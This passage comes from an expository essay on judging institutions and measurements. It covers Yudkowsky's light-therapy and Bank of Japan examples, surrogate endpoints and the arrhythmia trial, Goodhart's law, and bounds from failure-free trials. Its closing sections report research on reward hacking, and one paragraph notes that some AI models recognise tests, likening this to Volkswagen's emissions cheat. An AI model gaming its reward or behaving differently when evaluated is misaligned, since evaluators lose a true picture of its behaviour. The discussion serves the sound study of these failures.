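The blogger asked the same question and left it open. An outsider who follows the rule might wrongly condemn a system that works for reasons too subtle for them to notice. They might also see a mechanism that isn't there and trust a system that fails.

An invented example shows how these two error rates affect an analyst's conclusions. Suppose that 40 out of 100 public programmes work and 60 don't. The analyst looks for a mechanism that would make each one work. She finds one in 28 of the 40 that work, and wrongly thinks she has found one in 15 of the 60 that don't. Of the 43 programmes she trusts, 28 (65%) work. Of the 57 she judges to be failures, 45 (79%) are. Her analysis helps, since she is right about 73 programmes and would be right about only 60 if she called them all failures, but about one in five of those she judges to be failures actually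 work.

A determined cynic would do worse, because he can explain away every mechanism. He condemns all 100 programmes and is right about 60, the same number he would get right by condemning them without examining any. Yudkowsky likewise says that seeing the same thing everywhere amounts to being blind.

Nobody can calculate error rates from a handful of anecdotes, but other people have since checked both of Yudkowsky's main examples of his method.

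### Brighter light for winter depression

Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder (SAD), a depression that returns every winter. The standard treatment is to sit close to a bright lamp, called a light box, for half an hour a day. By 2014 she had tried an hour a day without success, but spending time in Chile during the northern winter had helped. Yudkowsky reasoned that she needed more light than the box gave, so he hung 130 LED bulbs around their home for about $600.

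Yudkowsky considered the objection that if his bulbs worked, a doctor or a company would already have noticed. Economists joke about a colleague who reasons the same way, ignoring a $20 note on the pavement because somebody would already have picked it up if it were real. By Yudkowsky's figures, about 7% of Americans have severe SAD and light boxes fail about half of the people who try them, so a better treatment could help some 9 million people, many of whom could afford $1,000 for it. He answered that medical research misses such opportunities so often that he wouldn't expect anyone to have tested even an obvious idea.

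This answer only affects how much we should infer from the lack of published reports. The evidence that the bulbs work came from the trip to Chile. Suppose that trip gave the idea a 30% chance of being right, and a search then finds no reports. If researchers had a 90% chance of reporting a treatment that worked, the idea's chance of being right falls to about 4%. If they had only a 20% chance of reporting it, the idea's chance falls to about 26%.

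At $600, though, the dispute hardly matters. With a 4% chance of success, the average cost per success would be about $15,000, which might still be a good deal for someone who would otherwise have to leave the country every winter.

Brienne's symptoms mostly disappeared in the winter of 2015. They improved less in 2016, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be moderately surprised if the treatment worked reliably for other people, but he thought it worth trying in severe cases that had not responded to other treatment.

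His account inspired a randomised trial. He helped raise money for it and contributed ideas to its initial design. *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2021) compared two treatments in 62 patients over four weeks. Thirty patients spent at least six hours a day in a very bright room at home, lit by 40 to 70 bulbs. The other 32 spent 30 minutes a day in front of a light box that gave 10,000 lux at 20 centimetres (lux measures how much light falls on a surface).

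On a scale of depressive symptoms, the bright-room group improved by an average of 11.6 points from a starting score of about 26, and the light-box group by 13.2 from about 28. The trial was too small to rank the treatments. A rough calculation from the spread of the results suggests that the true difference could be anything from 6 points in favour of the box to 3 points in favour of the room. Sandkühler and colleagues published the trial in *Depression and Anxiety* in 2022 and again concluded that the treatments seemed similarly effective.

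The trial had no placebo group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. *BioClock*, the plan for a later study of light therapy, describes an earlier trial in which 61% of SAD patients recovered under bright light, but so did 32% of those under dim light.

The study also wasn't a clean test of whether more light works better. The bulbs gave out at least 45 times as much light as a light box, but they hung much further away, so only about 1,400 to 1,800 lux reached the patients' eyes. Patients made up for this by spending more hours under the light. Those whose rooms measured above 1,400 lux improved by 16.7 points, compared with 8.9 for the rest. This is encouraging for Yudkowsky's theory, but the study didn't randomly assign patients to brighter or dimmer rooms, and people who hang their bulbs well may differ in other ways. Brightness also can't be all that matters, because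 Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011), in *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, found that 750 lux of bluish light worked as well as 10,000 lux of the usual kind.

Brienne's case raised the narrower question of whether bright rooms help people whom a light box hasn't helped. We can't tell from the trial, because Sandkühler and colleagues excluded anyone who had used light therapy in the previous four months and gave each patient only one of the two treatments. Suppose each treatment helps half of all patients. Bulbs would help everyone whom the box doesn't help if the treatments work for opposite halves, but none of them if they work for the same half. The trial's average results would be the same either way. To find out which is true, researchers would have to recruit patients whom a light box hadn't helped, then randomly assign them to either a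 bright room or more time with the box.

A more recent study would leave the same gap. *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (Giordano, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to compare a light box with lamps that fill a room with parallel beams, as the sun does. It gives hypotheses but no results, and the study also excludes anyone who has had light therapy in the previous four months.

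Medical research may not have overlooked an obvious treatment. Sandkühler and colleagues suggest that lighting a home so brightly was prohibitively expensive before LEDs improved. If so, the opportunity had only recently appeared. Researchers had also already studied bright rooms. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life* traces them to the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, where scientists built "light rooms" to study the effects of light on hormones. Others later adapted the idea for treatment. Sandkühler and colleagues list ten studies of such rooms, four of them on SAD, with sessions of up to two hours, but they found none that compared a light room with an ordinary light box.

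So Yudkowsky was right that nobody had run the comparison he needed. His explanation is less certain, because the comparison would also have been missing if researchers had merely been slow to respond to cheaper bulbs. The trial's funding does fit his model of research, in which a neglected project needs both an altruistic researcher and an altruistic funder. The money came from a private donor and a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism.

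### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's other, much more ambitious example was his belief before 2013 that Japan's central bank was creating too little money, and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. When prices fall year after year, people put off spending because their cash will buy more later, and companies put off investing because they expect fewer customers.

A sceptical friend asked how an amateur could know better than the Bank's economists. Yudkowsky pointed to incentives. The governors received no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody else could set the money supply. A trader who knew that the policy was bad couldn't profit from that knowledge, because share prices already reflected it. Such an error could therefore last for years. Yudkowsky had learned of it from economists who wrote blogs, particularly Scott Sumner, and judged that their arguments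 made sense and their predictions had come true.

This is a weaker argument than the one about gears. Yudkowsky wrote that it would have been no surprise if the governors had been competent, and not much of one if they hadn't. The incentives only removed a reason to presume the Bank was right. The case against it rested on what Sumner and others said about monetary policy. One critic objected that this makes the example weak support for trusting one's own judgement. Nobel laureates had also criticised the Bank, so even someone who always deferred to experts might have sided against it.

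In March 2013 Haruhiko Kuroda became governor of the Bank of Japan and set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that Japan's real GDP (its total output, adjusted for inflation) had been falling but immediately grew by 2.3%, which he took as confirmation.

Barnett (2023) checked this against official data in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, a post about Yudkowsky's book. Real GDP hadn't been falling before 2013, except during the global recession that began in 2008. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett could see no significant change in the trend after Kuroda took over, and no large effect on unemployment. The Bank didn't reach its 2% inflation target in any lasting way before 2022. Prices jumped in April 2014, but almost certainly because the government had raised its sales tax. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had offered the episode as proof that he could outdo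 the experts, when the data didn't support his account. Barnett didn't think the Bank had been wrong to print more money.

Sumner replied that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. He thought there was substantial evidence that Kuroda's policy had raised output for a time. Share prices had risen as if investors expected growth, and unemployment had fallen well below its level in the previous upswing. Japan's working-age population was also growing more slowly than before, so growth at the old trend rate might count as an improvement. But Sumner agreed that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, since printing money doesn't raise output in the long run.

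The arithmetic supports his doubt, but the claim isn't absurd. Japan's GDP was about $5 trillion. If tight money had kept growth one percentage point too low, the loss would have been $50 billion in the first year, $100 billion in the second and so on, for a total of just over $1 trillion after six years. The total would have reached several trillion only if the annual loss had kept rising for about a decade, and Sumner's point about the long run is a reason to expect it to stop rising.

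Some readers thought that nobody had tested Yudkowsky's view. Sumner's school wanted enough new money to produce inflation, and inflation barely rose, so perhaps the Bank never carried out the policy in full. This may be right, but it doesn't help Yudkowsky, who had claimed that his view was tested and passed. It is also a little too convenient, because if tight money really had been costing Japan trillions, even half of the policy should have produced an obvious improvement.

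*Rethinking Japan's Deflation Trap* (2016) suggests another explanation for the Bank's long delay. Officials may have hesitated to announce an inflation target because they knew they couldn't guarantee reaching it. A central bank can put new money into commercial banks, but most of the money in an economy comes from those banks' lending. If each bank keeps a fifth of every deposit and lends out the rest, a new deposit of $100 eventually leads to $400 of further deposits, but it leads to none if banks don't lend. Japanese banks had long lent to well-connected companies on the understanding that somebody would always rescue them, and had no workable way to deal with the failures when these companies began to collapse.

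If this is true, the governors held back because the task was harder than their critics believed. Their lack of bonuses would then explain very little. An outsider who knew only their incentives and the lack of inflation couldn't have told whether they were unwilling or unable to raise it.

### Anyone can invent a story of failure

No institution rewards everyone perfectly or shares all its information, so, as Yudkowsky warned, a careless critic can find fault with almost any institution. The critic can then use an adequacy argument as an excuse to ignore any experts they dislike. His example is someone who dismisses what physicists say about the Higgs boson on the grounds that the academic system is broken.

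Yudkowsky had nearly made that mistake himself. He bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by theory, after experiments had ruled out 90% of its possible masses. He had read attacks on string theory and suspected that theoretical physics wasn't sound enough to predict a new kind of particle. Physicists then found the Higgs boson in the remaining 10% of the mass range.

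His record with doctors is mixed too. He once feared that emergency-room staff were ignoring a girlfriend's stroke, but she was actually having her first migraine. Another time, a dermatologist's cream failed to cure his dandruff, and eight years later he got rid of it with an antifungal shampoo he found online. He concluded that doctors' competence varies so much, compared with what he can look up, that he has to check each time.

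He proposes several safeguards. One is to run an experiment or place a bet whenever it is easy to do so, and to take the result seriously even if it is a single case. Another is to pick a side in a dispute between experts rather than invent a theory, since it is much easier to judge which runner will win a race than to win it. He also suggests that a person might, with years of work, substantially improve on the world's knowledge of something at most twice in a lifetime, but might find a better solution to a problem of their own about once a year.

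These rules are sensible, but only some questions can be checked easily. Anyone with $600 can hang up light bulbs and see whether they help, but nobody can run Japan's economy twice to compare policies. Choosing between experts also requires understanding what they predict, and Yudkowsky seems to have made a mistake here. Sumner wanted the Bank to raise total spending, which includes inflation, but Yudkowsky looked for confirmation in real output.

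When direct checks are impossible, one can at least look at similar cases. A review of Yudkowsky's book, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), complains that he gives this method too little credit. Yudkowsky argues that it fails in new situations, where it may be unclear which cases are similar. The reviewer prefers the advice of Philip Tetlock, a forecasting researcher who found that the best forecasters look for comparisons even when an event seems unique. For the Bank of Japan, one could ask how often prominent economists have been right when they accused a central bank of a serious error.

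Military history offers a rough comparison of this kind, because later historians can examine decisions that earlier writers condemned. One of Yudkowsky's readers, who knew the subject well, thought early and popular accounts often allege mistakes that fuller research explains. For example, the German air force switched to bombing Britain at night in 1940 because it was losing too many aircraft by day, not through a blunder that cost it the battle. But the reader thought some of the alleged mistakes were real, such as Germany's failure to build its best night fighter in large numbers.

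Yudkowsky's most useful safeguard is to assume only as much dysfunction as the facts require. He illustrates it with the infants who suffered liver damage while American hospitals kept giving them soybean oil. Some parents drove for hours every month to fetch fish oil from Boston, which is strong evidence against the cynical explanation that the failure continued because parents didn't care. Each explanation for a failure also predicts other facts, which we can check.

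But to apply this rule, we need to know how large the failure is, and we can't learn that from incentives. If the Bank of Japan threw away trillions of dollars, its governors must have been extraordinarily careless or badly mistaken, but if they only gave up a few years of slightly faster growth, ordinary caution about a policy that few countries had tried would be enough to explain it.

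## What can measured outcomes show?

We have to measure a process's results to learn how much it achieves, but a good result alone isn't evidence for the process, because it might have happened anyway. Suppose the schools in a district all teach equally well and average 60 on a test, but luck raises or lowers each school's score by 10 points in any year. The ministry sends advisers to the schools that scored 50. The next year those schools average 60, as they would have without the advisers.

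### What would have happened otherwise?

The effect of a process is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe both for the same school in the same year, so an evaluator has to estimate the counterfactual from other schools.

A randomised trial assigns advisers to schools by chance. With enough schools, the two groups will be nearly alike, even in ways that nobody thought to measure, so a gap in results too large to be luck probably comes from the advisers. A natural comparison relies on a division that the evaluator didn't make, such as a border or a cut-off date. The study of hospital waiting times in England and Scotland was one of these. If long waits had fallen by 10 percentage points in England and 4 in Scotland (invented figures), the evaluator would attribute 6 points of the fall to the English targets.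 This assumes that waits in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, an assumption that randomisation would make unnecessary. But governments can rarely randomise whole countries, so a natural comparison is often the best evidence available.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

A comparison doesn't help much if the outcome arrives after the decision. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, a 1996 review by Fleming and DeMets, describes a trial of finasteride, a drug that might prevent prostate cancer. The trial could have needed more than 50,000 men to detect an effect on symptoms or deaths. The researchers instead counted cancers found by biopsy after seven years, which cut the number of men needed to about a third. The biopsy result was a surrogate endpoint, an early or cheap measurement used in place of the outcome that matters.

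Researchers often accepted a surrogate if it correlated well with the true outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, asked for more. By his definition, a measurement is a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. In practice this requires the measurement to predict the outcome, and it requires that

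P(outcome | measurement, treatment) = P(outcome | measurement)

This second condition is Prentice's criterion. Once we know a patient's measurement, knowing which treatment she had must not improve our prediction of her outcome. The measurement must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

A measurement can meet the criterion for some treatments but not for others. Blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. Records of how much people smoke might work for comparing anti-smoking lessons but would be useless for testing a pill against lung cancer.

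Prentice's example of breast screening shows how demanding the criterion is. Suppose a trial counts "advanced" cancers instead of deaths. If its definition of advanced is too narrow, women will die of cancers the trial didn't count, and screening may have affected their chances of survival. If the definition is too broad, it will include cancers at quite different stages, and screened women may survive these more often because doctors caught them earlier. To meet the criterion, the definition must leave out only cancers that are almost harmless, and screening must make no difference to survival once a woman's cancer counts as advanced.

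*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic. To check the standard for a new drug, researchers also have to follow people who take the drug until the true outcome occurs, which is what the researchers wanted to avoid.

### The surrogate paradox

Suppose a drug suppresses irregular heartbeats. A thousand patients take it and a thousand similar patients don't.

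| | Calm rhythm | Irregular rhythm | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the drug | 400 patients, 8 deaths (2%) | 600 patients, 36 deaths (6%) | 44 |
| With the drug | 900 patients, 45 deaths (5%) | 100 patients, 10 deaths (10%) | 55 |

The drug raises the share of patients with a calm rhythm from 40% to 90%. In both groups, patients with a calm rhythm die less often than the others, yet more patients die with the drug than without it. Someone who knew only the untreated patients' death rates (2% with a calm rhythm and 6% without) would have predicted 24 deaths among the 1,000 treated patients, 18 from the 900 with a calm rhythm and 6 from the other 100.

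In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that tracks the outcome, but the outcome still gets worse. VanderWeele (2013) warned in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* that this can happen even when the surrogate and the outcome are strongly correlated.

Prentice's criterion fails in the example because a patient with a calm rhythm has a 2% risk of death without the drug and a 5% risk with it. Only part of that difference is harm. The drug gave a calm rhythm to 500 patients who would otherwise have had an irregular one. If it had merely hidden their irregular beats, their risk of death would have stayed at 6%. The calm group would then have had 8 + 30 = 38 deaths, or about 4%, and the total would have stayed at 44. The drug caused the remaining 11 deaths. Since 4% is still higher than 2%, the criterion rules out useless drugs as well as dangerous ones.

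*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together exclude the paradox. A better measurement must not go with a worse outcome, the treatment must not make the measurement worse, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same measurement. The imaginary drug meets the first two. The third is harder to check because it requires following treated patients to the outcome.

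Even a perfect correlation between a measurement and an outcome doesn't guarantee that improving the measurement will improve the outcome. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows this with two straight lines on a graph. Suppose a patient's risk of death is exactly 1% per unit of some measurement without a drug, and 2% per unit with it. Within each group the correlation is perfect. But if the drug lowers the average measurement from 10 to 6, the average risk rises from 10% to 12%.

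Even if the surrogate really causes the outcome, a treatment that improves the surrogate on average can make the outcome worse, as *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out. Suppose a drug raises a blood measurement by one unit in 8 patients out of 10 and lowers it by one unit in the other 2. An extra unit gives each of the 8 one more month of life, but it gives each of the 2 ten more months. On average the drug raises the measurement, and raising the measurement lengthens life. However, the 8 gain 8 months in total and the 2 lose 20, so the drug shortens life on average.

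### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The standard real example also concerns irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, many patients have premature beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients had almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications, and many died suddenly. Doctors therefore expected suppressing the extra beats to save lives.

Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed irregular heartbeats effectively. The FDA approved them for patients whose arrhythmias were life-threatening or caused severe symptoms. According to Fleming and DeMets, more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took them, although nobody had run a trial to find out whether the drugs helped patients live longer.

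The reasoning was plausible. Around 8 to 15% of people who recovered from a heart attack died within the next year, about half of them suddenly, probably from arrhythmia. But earlier trials of such drugs had mostly been small. A pilot study with 500 patients showed that doctors could find suitable doses and that patients would keep taking the pills, but it was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

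The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute started the full trial in 1987. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes how the trial recruited patients who had had a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first tried the drugs on each patient and used a portable heart recorder to see whether the beats subsided. By the end of March 1989 the trial had recruited 2,309 patients, and the drugs had suppressed the beats in 1,727 of them. Only these patients entered the comparison. Each received at random either the drug that had suppressed their beats or a placebo (a dummy pill), and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The design favoured the drugs, because it left out everyone whose arrhythmia they had failed to suppress.

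After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The death rate was 2.5 times as high with the drugs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5, so chance is a poor explanation. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. The final count included a few more patients and deaths:

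| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Anything else | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The drugs were meant to prevent deaths from arrhythmia but had increased them, and the investigators did not know how. Fainting, chest pain and non-fatal arrhythmias were about equally common in both groups, so a trial that had recorded these less serious events but not deaths might have concluded that the drugs were safe.

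The organisers continued testing moricizine but stopped that part early too, in 1991. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) explains that more patients died in their first 14 days on the drug. Over the longer term, arrhythmia caused deaths or cardiac arrests in 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo, a difference that chance could easily explain.

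Without the placebo group, doctors might never have noticed the harm. According to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), 90% of patients on the first two drugs were alive after a year, compared with 95% on placebo. A death rate of 10% is within the 8 to 15% that doctors expected after a heart attack. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reported a one-year death rate of 3.9% in the placebo group and noted that this was low compared with earlier studies. The trial had apparently recruited patients who would have done unusually well without the drugs. Comparing the treated patients with those in earlier studies would have made the drugs look harmless, or even slightly helpful.

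*Preliminary report* stated that nobody knew whether the result applied to other kinds of patient. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines later extended it too far by warning against flecainide and similar drugs in people with forms of heart disease that the trial hadn't studied. Most of the trial's patients had never had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Such procedures are much more common now than in 1989, when the trial stopped. The trial therefore can't settle whether the drugs are safe for other patients.

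### When is a surrogate good enough?

Surrogates do sometimes work, but knowing that a treatment lowers cholesterol isn't enough to predict whether it will also reduce heart disease or deaths. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%. Deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths rose by 1%. In a later trial of a newer drug, simvastatin, cholesterol fell by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Hormone therapy for women after the menopause also lowers cholesterol, but *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* reports that a randomised trial found more heart disease among women who took it.

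Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates in early trials to choose which treatments to test in a large trial, and measuring the true outcome in the large trial. This is sensible, but waiting for the true outcome can also harm patients. In the same review, they worried about protease inhibitors, new HIV drugs that greatly reduced the virus in patients' blood but only for a short time. Protease inhibitors, combined with older drugs, soon helped to reduce AIDS deaths dramatically. Patients who had waited for proof of longer survival might have died before it arrived.

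Past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome can show whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also saved more lives. If they did, that is better evidence for the surrogate than a correlation among patients, because it concerns the effects of treatments. But there are seldom enough trials of similar treatments to make a precise prediction.

Some statisticians now try to measure the risk directly. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) proposes estimating the probability that the paradox will occur in a new study. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) does this by generating many possible relationships between surrogate and outcome, rather than assuming that the old relationship still holds.

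Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, score a surrogate by how well it would predict individual patients' benefits under the least favourable possibility that fits the data. They do this because several possibilities can fit the same data. Suppose half of treated patients recover and so do half of untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure a tenth of patients and harm another tenth, and no trial can tell these apart because nobody is both treated and untreated. A score of zero means that one might as well ignore the surrogate. As an example, they tested whether a change in kidney function after 18 months could replace the change after two years, which would save only six months.

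All of these methods require an assumption about how much a new treatment may differ from the old ones, or about which hidden patterns are plausible. A drug that kills in an entirely new way could violate any assumption based on earlier drugs.

### From a correlation to a target

People make the same mistake outside medicine when they find a number that goes with success and then reward others for raising it. Suppose a council finds that 80 of its 100 quick housing repair teams do good repairs, but only 30 of its 100 slow teams do. It starts paying for speed, so the slow teams mark jobs as finished before they are, and nobody changes anything else. Now all 200 teams look quick, and 110 of them, or 55%, do good repairs. That is as many as before, but the council can no longer use recorded speed to tell the good teams from the bad.

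The original correlation was real, as was the one between premature beats and sudden death, but it came from teams that were quick because they were skilled and well organised. Payment gave teams another reason to be quick, unrelated to skill, which the old data didn't cover. This is an example of Goodhart's law. Maximising the measure makes the problem worse, because it favours whatever raises the measure most easily and may push it far beyond the range in which anyone observed the correlation. Records of repairs that took between one and five days can't show what happens when a team has to finish in an hour.

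Suppose the council had also sent inspectors to recheck ten random repairs by each team, without paying anyone by the results. The teams would have no reason to game the inspections, so the results would still separate good teams from bad ones after speed had stopped doing so. In Chicago, the state test served as this kind of check when scores on the high-stakes test rose without a comparable rise on the state test. In the arrhythmia trial, doctors chose each patient's drug by counting abnormal heartbeats, and deaths served as the check.

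A measure kept out of the target keeps more of its value as evidence, but not always all of it. If head office reads the inspection reports before deciding whom to promote, the inspections are part of the target. Inspections may also miss the same problems as the target does, for instance if inspectors arrive the day after a repair and never see which repairs fail within a month.

The council can also make the measure less reliable by testing many schemes against it. Suppose it tries 20 useless schemes and keeps any that improves inspection results by an amount that chance alone would produce once in 20 tries. There is a 64% chance that at least one useless scheme will pass (1 − 0.95²⁰). The council should therefore inspect a fresh set of repairs before concluding that a scheme works.

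### A thousand clean trials

Some harms are so rare that a trial may not contain any. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends that surgeons who have seen no cases of a harm use a rule the statistician Hanley published in 1983. If none of n patients suffered the harm, we can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each trial fails with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that all n succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

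(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were any higher than 3/n, at least one failure would have appeared 95% of the time.

Suppose a product has passed 1,000 trials without a failure and people are about to use it 10 million times. The upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 1,000, so the trials can't rule out 30,000 failures, though the true number might be zero. A product that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 trials, and it would then fail about 1,000 times in the 10 million uses. The testers would need 30 million clean trials, three times the number of uses, to bring the bound down to one failure in 10 million.

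Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that treating the bound as a best guess can lead to poor decisions later. For example, a buyer might reject the new product, whose bound is 3 failures in 1,000 uses, in favour of an old one known to fail twice in 1,000, even though the new one is probably safer.

Winkler and colleagues suggest combining the trials with whatever else people know. If we start by treating every failure rate as equally likely, 1,000 trials without a failure lead us to expect about 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. Another standard way of expressing ignorance gives about 5,000. If dozens of very similar products have each failed about once in a million uses, the best estimate is closer to 10. Winkler and colleagues argue that it is better to be candid than conservative, and they are surely right when the task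 is to choose between products. But the last estimate is low mostly because of the claim that the products are similar, which the supplier has a strong incentive to make.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Recall the ambulance software that worked in 99 towns out of 100 and destroyed the address records in the other. If what matters is how a town stores its addresses, 1,000 successful calls in one town amount to little more than one trial. Fifty calls in each of 20 towns amount to about 20 trials, and the upper bound on the share of towns where the software fails is then about 14%, not 0.3%. (The exact formula gives slightly less than 3/n when n is small.)

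Conditions may also change. Suppose 1% of the 10 million uses happen in circumstances that the testers never tried, such as a flood that cuts the telephone lines. The clean trials place no limit on failures there, so all 100,000 of those uses could go wrong. With the 0.3% bound for the other uses, a total of up to about 130,000 failures would be consistent with the evidence. Users can also change the conditions, because some will look for ways to make a product fail once it is on sale, and whatever they find may become common.

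The bound fails more completely if the system behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls up during them. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. More laboratory tests would not have revealed this, because they would all have measured how the cars behaved in laboratories. Researchers found the excess emissions by driving the cars on public roads with portable instruments attached. Some AI models can also recognise tests. When a system can do this, the evaluator needs either tests that the system can't distinguish from ordinary use or measurements of ordinary use itself.

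## When is a training objective good enough, and for how much optimisation?

Evaluators can only test a system that already exists, but its designers would like to know before they spend months on training whether the reward they have written is good enough. Because a reward almost never captures everything they want, they need to know how far it can differ from their goal before training on it does harm.

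Researchers call this harm reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy reward in ways that serve the goal badly. A standard example is the boat that circled for points without finishing its race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a stranger case, in which engineers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit and instead got one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

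Reward hacking is common but not inevitable. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who hand-built flawed rewards for several simulated environments. Training on these rewards led to hacking in five of the nine cases.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues asked which proxies are safe however the training goes. They call a proxy and a goal hackable if there are two policies, A and B, for which

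proxy return of A < proxy return of B, but true return of A > true return of B

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. The definition allows ties, so two policies may have the same expected return under an unhackable proxy even when one has a higher expected true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A reward for the attic and bedroom alone is unhackable, because a higher score means at least one more of those rooms is clean, which is worth at least as much as a clean kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

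Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same reward is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more reward than cleaning the kitchen (2 rather than 1) but is worth less (2.5 rather than 3). Roughly, the designer can leave out details that together matter less than any one detail she keeps.

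These safe cases disappear if the robot can act at random. Take the reward that leaves out the kitchen, with each room worth 1 to the owner:

| What the robot does | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Cleans only the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Cleans everything | 2 | 3 |

Cleaning only the attic gets the robot halfway from the worst score to the best on the proxy, but only a third of the way on the goal. Now suppose the robot tosses a weighted coin each morning to decide whether to clean everything or nothing, and the probability of cleaning everything is between a third and a half, say 5/12. Its average score is then 0.83 on the proxy and 1.25 on the goal. Switching from the coin to cleaning only the attic therefore raises the proxy score and lowers the goal score.

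The same trick works whenever some policy lies at a different fraction of the way on the proxy than on the goal. The fractions match for every policy only if the proxy and the goal rank all policies in the same order. The only other unhackable proxy is a constant reward, which can't favour a worse policy because it gives every policy the same score.

Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for policies that choose at random separately in each situation, which is more realistic for robots than deciding a whole day's behaviour with one coin toss. The result also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly free of randomness, or only those that come close to the best proxy score, so concentrating on good policies doesn't make an imperfect proxy unhackable.

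### A correction, and the same problem in simulators

The theory is less restrictive when there are only finitely many policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues stated that every goal then has an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't just copy the goal's ranking of the policies, provided at least two of the policies behave differently.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that this condition is too weak. With only two policies, a proxy must either rank them as the goal does, reverse that ranking and so be hackable, or rank them equally and so be constant on those two policies. The proxy that the condition was supposed to guarantee therefore doesn't exist.

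The same happens with any number of policies that differ in only one respect, such as how often a robot cleans a single room. Every reward then either increases with more cleaning, decreases or stays the same. The paper states this exactly using a policy's visit counts, which are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If each policy is plotted as a point given by its visit counts, the theorem holds when the points don't all lie on one line. The paper regards the omission as a minor oversight, and most realistic sets of policies meet the corrected condition.

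The paper is mainly about a related problem with training agents in simulators, as designers often do. A policy that beats another in the simulator can lose to it in reality. The paper proves that, over the same rich sets of policies, any imperfect simulator allows such reversals unless it ranks all policies correctly or scores them all equally.

It also shows how to keep the reversals small. Suppose each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for what happens next are wrong by at most δ. Then the simulator and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction, as long as

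effective horizon < √(ε/δ)

The effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes rewards into account. With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, it can be up to 100 steps. Planning ten times as far ahead requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate.

Both results show that training on an imperfect proxy could go wrong, not that it will. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It counts cases in which a policy with a low proxy score happens to be very good for the goal, but training may never find such a policy. For example, they say that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Elsewhere they conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which seems too strong given that concession. They also give more cautious advice, which is to limit either the available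 policies or the optimisation, and to check the trained policy before using it.

### Does it beat the starting point?

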